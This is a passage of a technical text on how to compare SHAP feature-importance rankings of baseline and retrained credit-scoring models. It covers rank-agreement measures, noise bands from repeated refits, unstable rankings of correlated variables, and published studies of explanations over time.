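Variables with the same name may have different definitions in the two models. For example, one might use monthly income and the other annual income. Each model needs the figure it was trained to expect, but the analyst can still compare the two SHAP values as the effect of income. If a model is given the wrong figure, the mistake is hard to spot in its SHAP values. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* describes a test that deliberately switched body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of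 the data for a mortality model. A plot of the SHAP values kept the same general shape. The mistake was easier to see in SHAP values for the model's prediction errors than in those for its output, at least for people who had died.

The two models may store a categorical variable differently. Home ownership might be one column in the baseline and three yes-or-no columns (owner, mortgage and tenant) in the retrained model. Software from Seldon, a company that makes tools for running machine learning models, adds up the SHAP values of these columns to give one value per variable. The analyst has to add them before taking absolute values. If the three columns have SHAP values of +0.2, −0.1 and 0, home ownership raises the log odds by 0.1, but adding the absolute values would give 0.3.

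When a developer splits one late-payment variable into two, the SHAP values of the two new columns can be added together for the comparison. This sum can differ from the value the columns would get if they were treated as one variable from the start. Suppose an effect appears only when two late-payment columns and utilization all take the applicant's values. Shapley's formula gives each of the three a third of the effect, so late payments get two thirds. If the two columns count as a single variable, late payments get half.

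### How many variables a model uses

"The number of variables" can mean at least four things:

- The number the developer offered to the training program.
- The number the model uses, meaning those that appear in at least one split.
- The number whose importance is above some threshold.
- The effective number, which takes account of how evenly importance is spread.

To calculate the effective number, let $s_i$ be variable $i$'s share of total importance. Then

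$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If ten variables have equal shares, the effective number is 10. If one variable has nearly all the importance, it is close to 1.

Suppose the importance shares in a baseline model are 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and after retraining they are 45, 30, 10, 5, 5 and 5%.

| Meaning | Baseline | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | 12 | 15 |
| Used | 4 | 6 |
| At least 10% of importance | 4 | 3 |
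| Effective number | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The retrained model uses two more variables than the baseline, but importance is slightly more concentrated. The most important variable's share has grown from 40% to 45%, while the three least important together account for 15%. The number of variables above an importance threshold depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Lowering it from 10% to 5% would raise the count from 4 to 6.

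The effective number also has more than one definition. A common alternative uses entropy, $\exp\left(-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i\right)$, which gives more weight to small shares. In this example it rises from 3.6 to 4.1, which indicates that reliance broadened, while the other formula indicates that it narrowed. Both results reflect real changes, because the largest share grew and the tail became longer. A report on a retrained model should therefore state which formula it uses and show the shares.

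For many tree models, the number of variables used is the least informative count. A program that considers only a random subset of variables at a time will often split on weak ones because the subset contains nothing better. In every fraud detection model and time period Ozechi examined, between 362 and 367 of the 376 variables had some importance.

### Comparing the rankings

Four measures are common for comparing importance between models. The table gives invented importances for five variables, with ranks in brackets.

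| Variable | Baseline | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 0.50 (1) | 0.44 (2) |
| Late payments | 0.46 (2) | 0.48 (1) |
| Recent inquiries | 0.12 (3) | 0.08 (4) |
| Income | 0.10 (4) | 0.03 (5) |
| Age of file | 0.04 (5) | 0.11 (3) |

Spearman correlation measures how far the variables move in the ranking. With $n$ variables, no ties and a difference $d_i$ between variable $i$'s two ranks, it is

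$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here the age of the file moves two places and every other variable moves one. The squared differences sum to 8, so the correlation is $1-48/120=0.6$.

Kendall correlation compares the variables in pairs. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five variables make ten pairs. Seven keep their order and three reverse, which gives $(7-3)/10=0.4$.

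Top-$k$ overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, is the number of variables that appear in both models' top $k$ divided by the number that appear in either. The two top-three lists share utilization and late payments, out of four different variables in total, so the overlap is 0.5.

Cosine similarity uses the importances instead of the ranks. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are variable $i$'s importances in the two models, it is

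$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

For the table, this comes to 0.98.

A lender could thus report agreement of 0.4 to 0.98 for the same two models. Cosine similarity is high because utilization and late payments dominate both models and their importances barely changed, but those small changes were enough to reverse the order of the two features. Hwang and colleagues saw a similar contrast on their larger credit dataset. They measured the distance between repeated explanations of the same applicant and found that practically none of the distances exceeded their threshold for a large change when they compared the values, while 10% to 65% did when they compared top-three overlap, depending on the model and on how they sampled the reference records.

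Spearman and Kendall correlations depend on every variable, including those that hardly matter. Suppose both models also have five trivial variables and rank them in the same order at the bottom. Spearman correlation then rises from 0.6 to 0.95 and Kendall from 0.4 to 0.87, although the top of each ranking is unchanged.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) compares six models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air. The models have 47 variables, most of which barely matter. Spearman correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, but the average overlap of their top fives was only 0.44, which is about the overlap between two models that share three of their top five variables. The trivial variables can raise the correlation if the models rank them similarly, or lower it if their order is mostly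 random.

Top-$k$ overlap leaves out low-ranked variables, but it also doesn't account for the order within the top group. The top-two overlap in the table is 1.0 even though the leading variable changed. The result also depends on $k$, and a tiny change can move a variable into or out of the top group. Rank-biased overlap, which Hwang and colleagues also use, averages agreement over every depth of the ranking and gives the top more weight.

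All four measures miss changes in the overall size of the variables' effects and in their direction. If every variable's importance doubled after retraining, the measures would stay the same, even though each variable would move scores twice as far. They also miss changes in direction because importance is calculated from absolute values. If higher income lowered risk in the baseline model but raised it by the same amount in the retrained model, income would keep its importance and rank. To catch both kinds of change, the analyst should compare total importance and plot each variable's SHAP values against the variable itself for both models.

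*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), which audits explanations of multi-year field trials, points out that agreement across cosine similarity, Spearman correlation, top-five overlap and sign agreement is not repeated confirmation of one result. For a lender, top-$k$ overlap and changes of the leading variable are probably the most useful measures, since a refusal notice gives only a few reasons. How low a figure has to be to be meaningful depends on how much rankings move when the data stay the same, which the next section covers.

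### Separating the model from the applicants

Lenders often explain each model on applicants from its own period, so comparing the explanations mixes changes in the model with changes in the applicants. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, retrained an XGBoost model each year on a lending dataset covering 2015 to 2024 and explained each version on that year's applicants. From one year to the next, cosine similarity was between 0.991 and 0.998, Kendall correlation between 0.758 and 0.912, and top-ten overlap between 0.818 and 1. An overlap of 0.818 means that nine of the ten leading variables were the same. The rankings moved more than the cosine figures suggest, but this design can't show whether the model had changed or just the people it scored.

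Running both models on both sets of applicants separates the two. In this illustration, the figures are the importance of utilization:

| | Old applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline model** | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| **Retrained model** | 0.42 | 0.50 |

A lender that explained the baseline model on the old applicants and the retrained model on the new ones would see a rise of 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50. Changing the model adds 0.12 for the old applicants and 0.14 for the new ones. Changing the applicants adds 0.06 under the baseline model and 0.08 under the retrained one. Averaging each pair attributes 0.13 of the rise to the model and 0.07 to the applicants.

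This is Shapley's formula again, with the two changes in place of variables. The reference group must be the same in all four cells. If the lender also wants to see the effect of updating the reference group, that update becomes a third change, which requires eight cells and an average over six orders.

SHAP values don't depend on whether a borrower repaid, so a lender can fill in the table with its newest applicants without waiting for their loans to mature. The cell for the retrained model and old applicants can be harder to fill. If the retrained model uses bank-account data that the lender didn't collect before, it can't score the old applicants properly. The lender has to use an earlier group for whom it has both kinds of data, or accept that it can't fully separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new applicants.

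Wu's audit covers three of the four combinations of model and data, leaving out the later models on the earlier transactions. Wu trained a fraud model on the first three months, then kept one version fixed and retrained another every month. Across all transactions, the lowest Kendall correlation with the first month's ranking was 0.97 for the fixed model and 0.71 with retraining. This suggests that retraining changed the ranking far more than the new transactions did. However, some of the gap may come from Wu's use of path-dependent TreeSHAP, because each retraining also changed the reference group.

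Ozechi's experiment comes closer to testing every model on every period. Ozechi trained one detector on the early data and four more on later periods, then ran all five on each of the later periods. The original model's effective number of variables, calculated from entropy, rose from 206 to 222 between the first and last periods. Because that model had not changed, the rise came entirely from the transactions. On the same transactions, the retrained models spread importance more widely across variables than the original did. This difference comes from the models, but it may not be due to the age of their data, because each retrained model had only a sixth as many training records as the original.

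Even a full crossing doesn't show which changes in retraining produced the model's share of 0.13. The lender needs further comparisons to find out.

### Comparing individual applicants

A feature's overall importance can stay the same after retraining even when its SHAP values for individual applicants change. For example, if income's SHAP value is 0.5 for one applicant and 0.1 for another, and retraining swaps the two, the average is 0.3 both before and after. The analyst therefore also has to compare the values for each applicant.

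For one applicant, additivity links the change in the score to the changes in the explanation:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)=\bigl[v_{\text{new}}(\varnothing)-v_{\text{old}}(\varnothing)\bigr]+\sum_i\bigl[\phi_i^{\text{new}}-\phi_i^{\text{old}}\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the change in the reference score. It can move even when the reference group stays the same, because the retrained model may score those people differently. The individual changes on the right can be nonzero even when they sum to zero.

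The three-variable model from the previous section gives an example. Its log odds were $-2.0+1.0u+0.8d+0.4a+0.6ud$, where $u$ is high utilization, $d$ a late payment and $a$ a short file. Suppose retraining produces

$$-2.0+0.7u+1.1d+0.4a+0.6ud$$

The retrained model puts 0.3 less weight on high utilization and 0.3 more on a late payment. For the applicant with all three problems, compared with a reference person who has none, the results are:

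| | Baseline | Retrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Utilization | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Late payment | 1.1 | 1.4 | +0.3 |
| Short file | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Applicant's score** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0** |

Both models give this applicant a 69% probability of default, but the leading variable is utilization in the baseline model and the late payment in the retrained one. Both explanations are correct because each describes how a different model reaches that score.

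Checks on scores and decisions would miss this applicant. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 25%. For someone whose only problem is high utilization, the probability falls from 27% to 21%, so the retrained model approves a person the baseline refused. For someone whose only problem is a late payment, it rises from 23% to 29%, and that person loses approval. A swap-set analysis would include both people but not the applicant with all three problems.

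Retraining can also change every applicant's score without changing any SHAP values. If it only raised the model's constant from −2.0 to −1.7, every applicant's log odds would rise by 0.3. The reference score would rise by the same amount, so the SHAP values would stay the same. A lender that looked only at SHAP values would miss a change that could lead to many more refusals.

Whether the leading variable switches also depends on the reference group. When the reference is someone whose only problem is a late payment, utilization's SHAP value falls from 1.6 to 1.3 and the late payment's stays at zero, so utilization leads in both models. The late payment's value rose by 0.3 in the first comparison, but here the reference score rises by that amount instead, from −1.2 to −0.9.

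With a cutoff of 25%, the baseline model would approve the reference person but the retrained model would refuse them. A lender that defines its reference group as "approved applicants" would therefore get a different group from each model. It can avoid this by choosing applicants whom both models approve and using the same records throughout the comparison.

A useful summary across many applicants is the percentage whose leading variable changed, along with how far apart their top two variables were before retraining. A switch between variables with values of 1.01 and 1.00 is less informative than one between variables with values of 1.3 and 0.6. The lender should calculate both figures separately for refused applicants, because an average over everyone can hide larger changes in this group. Wu found that, under the fixed model, importance shares moved by an average of 0.057 a month for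 fraudulent transactions and 0.012 for all transactions.

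## How much rankings move when the data stay the same

A lender can train a model twice on the same loans and get two different rankings because the training seed differs. A change in the ranking after retraining is therefore informative only if it is larger than the change that a new seed or another sample of the same loans would produce.

### One hundred seeds on the same accounts

Lin and Wang used data on 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan to measure the effect of the seed. They trained 100 XGBoost models to predict default in October 2005 from the previous six months of records, changing only the seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781. The table shows the importance ranks of some of the 79 variables.

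| Variable | Rank across the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Two months behind in September | 2nd in 93, otherwise 1st or 3rd |
| September bill | 3rd to 5th |
| Amount paid in September | 3rd to 7th |
| Amount paid in August | 4th to 9th |
| Used revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Eight months behind in April | 79th in all 100 |

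The top two variables hardly changed rank, but rankings only a few places lower were less stable. The amount paid in August had the fifth-best average rank, yet it fell outside the top five in 49 of the 100 models.

Lin and Wang summarized the agreement between all 100 rankings with Kendall's W. For $m$ models and $n$ variables, let $R_i$ be the sum of variable $i$'s ranks across the models and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Then

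$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

W is 1 if every model gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Here it was 0.9775, which seems hard to reconcile with a variable whose rank ranged from 15th to 61st.

W measures the share of variation in ranks that comes from lasting differences between variables. The rest, 2.25%, comes from variables moving between models. Ranks from 1 to 79 have a variance of $(79^2-1)/12=520$, and 2.25% of that is 11.7. Its square root is 3.4, so a typical variable moved about 3.4 places around its own average. That is a small move in a list of 79 but a large one for a refusal notice that gives four reasons. A single variable whose rank has a standard deviation of ten places lowers W by only 0.0024.

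In the version later published in the journal *Risks*, Lin and Wang also report a W of 0.93 for the top five variables and 0.34 for six variables in the middle of the ranking. These figures come from the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm its results. Lin and Wang picked those six because their ranks were the most scattered, so 0.34 is a worst case.

Lin and Wang's data preparation probably affected the results too. The dataset has 23 variables, but they turned each category into its own yes-or-no column, which produced 79 columns. Importance is therefore divided among the column for using revolving credit in August, the columns for the other August categories, and those for the same category in neighboring months. Other columns are nearly empty. Only two of the 30,000 accounts were eight months behind in April, so that column was bound to rank last, and its steady position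 raises W. Adding each month's columns back together might give a steadier ranking, but Lin and Wang ranked them separately. They also tested only one dataset and one type of model.

A high figure for the full list therefore says little about the top, as with the freight models that Balfaqih and Arief compared.

### Why correlated variables trade places

Suppose utilization has an importance of 0.30 and late payments have 0.20. The developer then adds a near copy, such as bank-card utilization alongside utilization across all revolving accounts. If the model relies on the two equally, each has an importance of 0.15. Both rank below late payments, although the model relies on utilization as much as before.

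The split can also be uneven. The copies might get 0.25 and 0.05 with one seed, and 0.05 and 0.25 with another. The top-ranked variable could therefore be either copy or, if the split is even, late payments, depending on the seed.

Boosting tends to divide importance unevenly between interchangeable variables. Once an early tree has used one, it has captured most of what the other could contribute, so later trees gain less from using the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) derives a formula for this imbalance. If two interchangeable variables have a correlation of $\rho$, the one the model uses first should get $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other. The formula gets the direction right but greatly overstates the size. At a correlation of 0.9 it gives a ratio of 5.3, but the paper's split counts in simulated models gave about 1.3 for trees of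 depth three and 1.9 for depth six.

### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues also proved that no ranking can meet three demands at once when a model contains such variables. They define the demands as follows:

- **Faithful.** If one variable has a higher importance than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
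- **Complete.** For any two variables, the ranking puts one above the other, so it allows no ties.

The proof assumes that, for any two variables in a correlated group, the training process can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. Suppose a ranking meets all three demands. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two variables above the other, and because it is stable, it keeps that order for every model. But the lower-ranked variable is more important in one of the models, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

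The assumption is easiest to justify when two variables are interchangeable in the data. Swapping their roles in a model gives another model that is just as accurate but has their importances reversed. If the training process treats the variables alike, each order occurs half the time.

The theorem's practical importance depends mostly on how often its assumption holds. A single model with the reverse order is enough to violate stability, so the theorem doesn't show that reversals are common. Caraker and colleagues measured how common they are using the flip rate, which is how often refitting reverses the order of two variables and can be at most 50%.

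| Data | Pair of variables | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei | 0.98 | 48% |
| Breast cancer | Average area and average number of concave points | 0.82 | 2% |
| German loans | Job and telephone ownership | Above 0.3 | 40% |
| Simulated credit files | Income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.99 | 8% |
| Simulated credit files | Income and credit score | 0.98 | 0% |
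| LendingClub loans | Age and length of credit history | 0.86 | About 0% |

The ranking of two correlated variables is unstable only if they also have similar importance. In the LendingClub data, age was about three times as important as the length of the credit history, so refitting never came close to reversing their order. The figure of 40% for the German loans is rough because it comes from only five models.

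The breast cancer models differed in both their seed and their split between training and test data, so their figures reflect both effects. Across these models, 37% of all pairs had a flip rate above 10%. With the data held fixed, the share fell to 23%.

It is also unclear how large a difference in importance must be to settle which of two variables ranks higher. For two variables with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one of the paper's simulations and zero in another.

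The problem is still common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, and 52 of the datasets had at least one correlated pair of features with a flip rate above 10%. Explanations for individual applicants can be even less stable, because averaging over applicants smooths out some of the movement. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, the researchers trained 25 models and found that the top reason differed between models for 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants. Many of these switches were between salary and bonuses, and a lender could have avoided those by reporting both as income.

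Since the three demands conflict, a lender has to relax one of them:

- **Without stability,** it can explain each model exactly and rank every variable. This is what ordinary SHAP values do for a single model. The order of near copies may reverse the next time the lender trains the model.
- **Without completeness,** it can report the near copies as tied. The ranking then stays the same from one model to the next, but it no longer shows which copy a particular model used more.
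- **Without faithfulness,** it can fix an order in advance, such as always listing card utilization first. For interchangeable variables, this order is wrong for half of the models.

When comparing models, features whose order changes with the random seed are better reported as tied than in a fixed order. An explanation of a particular refusal still has to use the ranking from the model that scored the applicant, even if another seed would have changed it.

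### Error in the SHAP values themselves

Rankings can also move because SHAP values are estimates. They depend on the sample of reference records and, for most models other than trees, on sampled subsets of variables. Unlike training noise, this sampling error shrinks with more computing time on the same model.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) introduces a test of whether sampling error could explain a variable's rank. The test compares the top-ranked variable with every variable below it and allows for the possibility that the top variable ranked first by chance. If the comparison with the second-ranked variable is the least conclusive, the top rank is significant at the 5% level when the gap between their two values, divided by the standard error of that gap, exceeds 1.96.

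Suppose an applicant's SHAP values are 1.30 for utilization and 1.20 for a late payment, each with a standard error of 0.04. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.04^2+0.04^2}=0.057$, and $0.10/0.057$ is about 1.8, so the test can't confirm that utilization ranks higher. Because standard errors fall with the square root of the number of samples, the analyst would need about a quarter more samples to confirm the order if the gap stayed the same. If the gap were half as large, the analyst would need about five times the original number.

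Goldwasser and Hooker tried the test on neural networks, including one trained on the German loans. They explained the decisions for 30 applicants 50 times each. At the 5% level, they couldn't confirm even the leading variable for more than a quarter of the applicants. But passing the test only confirms the ranking for that one model, and retraining with a different seed could still reverse it.

Hwang and colleagues measured how much explanations changed when they kept the model fixed and changed the reference records, and then when they kept the explanation settings fixed and retrained the model. Retraining generally had the larger effect on the 988 German loans, but changing the reference records had the larger effect on a credit dataset of 45,000 borrowers. This is likely because a model trained on more loans varies less between retrainings, while the reference group had only 100 records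 in both cases. The leading variables could change even for applicants whose outcome the model predicted with high confidence.

Caraker and colleagues ran a similar check on their breast cancer data, from only 569 patients. They explained one neural network 20 times, with a new set of 50 reference records each time, and 11% of the pairs had a flip rate above 10%. With 200 reference records, the share fell to 4%. When they trained 20 different networks instead, the share was 87%.

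A lender with a large dataset should therefore check its reference group before attributing ranking changes to the training seed. If drawing new reference records changes the SHAP ranking for a fixed model, the group is too small.

### A noise band for the baseline model

To find out which changes after retraining need an explanation, the lender can measure how much the baseline model's own ranking varies:

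1. Refit the baseline 100 times with its original settings, using a new seed and a new random sample of the original loans each time.
2. Calculate importance for every refit on the same applicants, with the same reference group and the interventional version of TreeSHAP.
3. Record the range of ranks and the range of importance for each variable. These ranges are the noise band.
4. Compare the retrained model with the noise band, and treat only the variables outside it as candidates for explanation.

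*Shapley variable importance clouds* is an earlier example of this approach. In it, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths in intensive care with 350 logistic regressions, all with prediction errors within 5% of the best model's. For each variable, they separated the uncertainty within a model from the differences between models, then calculated the range in which its importance would probably fall in another good model. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, ranked 14th by SHAP importance in the best model but was among the top seven in 19 of the 350. Their ranges are not directly comparable with a lender's, because they measured importance by how much a variable improves the predictions and sampled models near the best one instead of retraining.

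Changing only the seed may not be enough to set the band. If XGBoost uses all the loans and variables for every tree, the seed has no effect. With that setup, Caraker and colleagues got 50 identical rankings from 50 seeds. A lender that tested only seeds would then conclude that its ranking had no noise. Retraining on newer loans also brings in different borrowers, even if the borrower population hasn't changed, so the band should include that variation. On the breast cancer data, new seeds gave 67 pairs a flip rate above 10%, and new 80% samples of the patients with the seed fixed gave 45.

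Two common ways to resample the loans are bootstrap samples and random samples of 80% of the loans. A bootstrap sample draws as many loans as the original dataset has, with replacement. It leaves out about 37% of the loans and repeats others, which can exaggerate the noise. The 80% samples overlap heavily, which can understate the noise. Trying both shows whether the conclusions depend on the method. If the retrained model was trained on fewer loans than the baseline, the refits should use samples of that smaller size, because models trained on less data usually vary more.

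The table applies an invented noise band to the two rankings from the previous section.

| Variable | Baseline rank | Range over 100 refits | Retrained rank | Outside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 1 | 1–2 | 2 | No |
| Late payments | 2 | 1–2 | 1 | No |
| Recent inquiries | 3 | 3–4 | 4 | No |
| Income | 4 | 3–5 | 5 | No |
| Age of file | 5 | 4–5 | 3 | Yes |

Every variable changed rank after retraining, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.6, but just one of the changes needs an explanation. Late payments moving to first place isn't evidence of a real change, because they sometimes ranked first when the baseline model was refit on the same data.

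Ranks alone can miss a change in size. Income's importance fell from 0.10 to 0.03. If the refits gave values between 0.07 and 0.12, the new value is outside the noise band even though income's rank is inside it. One way to compare how much importance varies across variables is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a variable's importance divided by its average. Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck include it in a set of stability tests for credit models in *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, along with measures for rankings and individual explanations. They propose running these tests on altered versions of the data and conclude that accuracy alone doesn't show that a credit model is reliable.

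Some variables will fall outside the band by chance. If nothing but the seed and the sample changed, each variable in a new refit would fall outside the full range of 100 earlier refits about 2% of the time. Among 79 variables, that would produce one or two false alarms. With only 25 earlier refits, the rate would be nearly 8%, or about six false alarms.

The lender can measure the noise in individual explanations in the same way. Suppose two refits of the baseline typically give different leading variables for 15% of refused applicants. If the retrained model and a typical refit give different leading variables for 17%, the new loans explain little of the difference between them. The lender still has to give affected applicants the new reasons, because the model that refuses them uses the variables differently.

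### Groups, averages and ties

A noise band can be so wide that it is almost useless, particularly for variables that are near copies of each other. Treating the copies as one variable often narrows the band. In the utilization example, we can add the two copies' SHAP values for each applicant before averaging across applicants. If both copies move each applicant's score in the same direction, the pair's importance is 0.30 however the model divides it between them. Utilization then stays ahead of late payments, which have an importance of 0.20.

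The lender should choose the groups before it compares the models, because the result can depend on the groups. Caraker and colleagues usually look for pairs with a correlation above 0.5, but they lowered the threshold to 0.3 for the German loans. A group that works well for monitoring may be too broad for a refusal notice.

Averaging importance over many refits is another way to get a steadier ranking. How many the lender needs depends on the average gap $\Delta$ between two variables and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that gap from one refit to the next. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, a single refit reverses the average order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. To reduce this to 5%, the lender has to average at least

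$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. With a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, a single refit reverses the order 31% of the time, and averaging 11 models brings this down to 5%. Halving the gap raises the number to 44. Caraker and colleagues generally recommend 25 models, but even that left a flip rate of 30% for the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei. Their formula gives about 120 models for that pair.

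If the gap is too small to show which variable ranks higher, the lender can report a tie. Caraker and colleagues do this when the average gap, divided by its standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, is below 1.96. In the example, the ratio is 1.1 with five models, which counts as a tie, but rises to 2.5 with 25 models. A tie therefore means that the lender couldn't rank the variables from these refits, but might be able to with more. Caraker and colleagues also call pairs above 1.96 stable, which goes too far. With 25 models, the average order in the example is fairly certain, but a single new model would still have a 31% chance of reversing it.

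An averaged ranking describes what the training process tends to produce. It's a good baseline for judging a retrained model, but it can't explain a refusal by one model. A lender could avoid this problem by scoring applicants with the average log odds of all 25 models. If the reference group is the same, the SHAP values for the averaged model are the averages of the individual models' SHAP values, so the steadier explanation would also be the correct one for the applicant's score. But the lender would have to validate, run and maintain 25 models instead of one.

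## What changes after retraining on newer data

A change outside the noise band probably isn't due to chance. The cause may be a new pattern of default, or a change in the applicants, the approval policy, the model's settings or the data supply. The SHAP values can look much the same in each case, so the lender needs further tests to tell them apart.

### Explanations over time

Studies of explanations over time differ in what they keep fixed. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, used the same lending model while the applicants changed. John changed both the model and the applicants. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) compares two models on the same borrowers. Wu and Ozechi studied fraud detectors.

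| Study | Data | What changed | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari | Real LendingClub loans, 2017 and 2018 | Applicants only | Spearman 0.996 |
| John | Lending data, apparently simulated, 2015–2024 | Model and applicants | Kendall 0.758 to 0.912, cosine 0.991 to 0.998 |
| *Predicting Consumer Default* | Real credit files, 2008 | Model only | Four of the top five variables the same |
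| Wu, fixed model | Synthetic card transactions | Transactions only | Kendall 0.97 or higher |
| Wu, monthly retraining | The same transactions | Model and transactions | Kendall 0.71 or higher |
| Ozechi, fixed model | Real online card transactions | Transactions only | Rank correlation 0.81 to 0.83 |

Tiwari's ranking of 18 variables barely changed, even though some of the inputs had shifted considerably. The Spearman correlation of 0.9959 means that two pairs of adjacent variables swapped places and the rest kept their ranks. But the same XGBoost model, trained on loans from 2007 to 2016, produced both rankings, so we can't tell from this result how much retraining would have changed the ranking.

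Ozechi's fixed detector was less stable, probably because it spread importance over 376 variables. The top five accounted for only 17% to 18% of the total importance, so small changes were enough to change the ranking.

John trained each yearly model on all the earlier years, so it shared most of its training data with the previous one. The borrowers appear to be simulated, since John writes of simulated recessions and leaves tests on real bank data to future work. In downturns, income and employment status became more influential and the credit score less so. Unemployment in the data also rose from about 5% to over 15%, and more unemployed applicants could raise the importance of employment status even in a model that hadn't changed. The shift looks like sensible adaptation, but the change in applicants may explain part of it.

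John also tried replacing the reference group with more recent applicants each time, and the explanations became steadier. Steadier explanations aren't necessarily better for a lender, because a correct explanation has to change if the link between income and default has changed.

In Wu's audit, monthly retraining raised the average movement of importance shares from 0.012 to 0.037, and from 0.057 to 0.074 for fraudulent transactions alone. Wu gives no confidence ranges, so some of the extra movement may be training noise. These figures are also a poor guide to how fast a credit model's explanations should move, because they come from fraud detection, and fraudsters deliberately change their methods to avoid being caught, while borrowers mostly don't.

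*Predicting Consumer Default* gives the most direct comparison of lending models, using files from the credit bureau Experian. Its models combine a neural network with boosted trees and predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind within two years. One was trained on data from borrowers in early 2006 and another on data from borrowers in early 2008. The table gives the importance of six variables in percentage points of default probability, with ranks in brackets.

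| Variable | 2006 model, 2006 borrowers | 2006 model, 2008 borrowers | 2008 model, 2008 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt | 6.3 (1) | 6.4 (1) | 5.4 (1) |
| Number of mortgages | 4.9 (2) | 4.4 (2) | 3.3 (3) |
| Worst payment status on any account | 2.7 (3) | 2.7 (3) | 3.2 (4) |
| Number of open credit cards | 2.4 (4) | 2.3 (4) | 3.7 (2) |
| Time since last payment 30–180 days late | 2.4 (5) | 2.0 (5) | 0.4 (34) |
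| Installment accounts | 1.5 (6) | 1.5 (7) | 2.7 (5) |

The ranking hardly changes between the first and second columns, which differ only in the borrowers. The time since the last late payment drops from 5th to 34th between the second and third columns, where only the model changes. The columns cover three of the four combinations of borrowers and model, and across these three, most of the change comes from the model.

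The study doesn't report how much its SHAP values vary by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. In Lin and Wang's 100 models, the variable with the fifth-best average rank never fell below ninth. A more serious weakness is that the 2008 model was trained on borrowers from the same quarter the study uses to explain it, so memorized details may inflate some of its SHAP values. Its training data also includes borrower outcomes from as late as 2010, so no lender could have used it in 2008.

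Accuracy alone would not have revealed this change. The study also tested models on borrowers from two years after their training data. From 2006 to 2009, the models' average error (cross-entropy loss) stayed between 0.313 and 0.327 in every quarter.

### More variables or fewer

A retrained model may use more variables because they contain new information, because its penalties are weaker, or because some of the variables are duplicates.

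Tiwari added the interest rate, the monthly installment and LendingClub's own risk grade to a model with 15 variables. This raised the AUC from 0.699 to 0.720 on a random split of the loans. The three additions gave the model less new information than their number suggests, because the installment can be calculated from the loan amount, the term and the interest rate, which are also in the larger model.

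In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained an XGBoost model on LendingClub loans issued up to July 2015 and ranked its 87 columns by SHAP importance. They then used the top-ranked columns to train a simpler model that adds up a separate curve for each column. With 10 columns, a reduction of 88.5%, the simpler model performed about as well on later loans as the full XGBoost model, and adding more columns did not substantially improve it.

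Two developers could use 10 or 87 columns for the same loans and get similar accuracy. The number of variables is partly a design choice, so a change after retraining may reflect only a different developer's preference. The count also depends on whether one counts columns or original variables. XGBoost's top ten columns come from eight original variables, because home ownership and loan purpose supply two each. The full models reached an AUC of only about 0.67, so a lender with richer data might lose more accuracy by removing as many columns.

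Penalties affect the count through the quantity that XGBoost minimizes:

$$\sum_i \ell(y_i,\hat y_i)+\sum_k\Bigl(\gamma T_k+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\lVert w_k\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

The first sum is the prediction error over all loans, where $y_i$ is the outcome and $\hat y_i$ the prediction. The second sum adds a penalty for each tree $k$, which depends on its number of leaves $T_k$ and the values $w_k$ in them. Every split adds a leaf, so a split is worthwhile only if it reduces the rest of the total by more than $\gamma$. If a developer lowers $\gamma$, weaker variables enter the model.

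A larger dataset can also bring weak variables into the model with $\gamma$ unchanged, because the error is summed over all loans, while the penalty per split is fixed. Suppose $\gamma$ is 5 and a split on a weak variable reduces the error by 3 on 100,000 loans, so the variable stays out of the model. On 200,000 similar loans, the same split reduces the error by about 6, and the variable enters the model even though its link to default is no stronger.

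To check whether the added variables provide new information, the lender can refit the retrained model without them and compare the two versions on later loans. It should remove related variables together. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two identical late-payment indicators. Removing either one doesn't make the predictions worse, because the other carries the same information, but removing both does.

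### A changed rank

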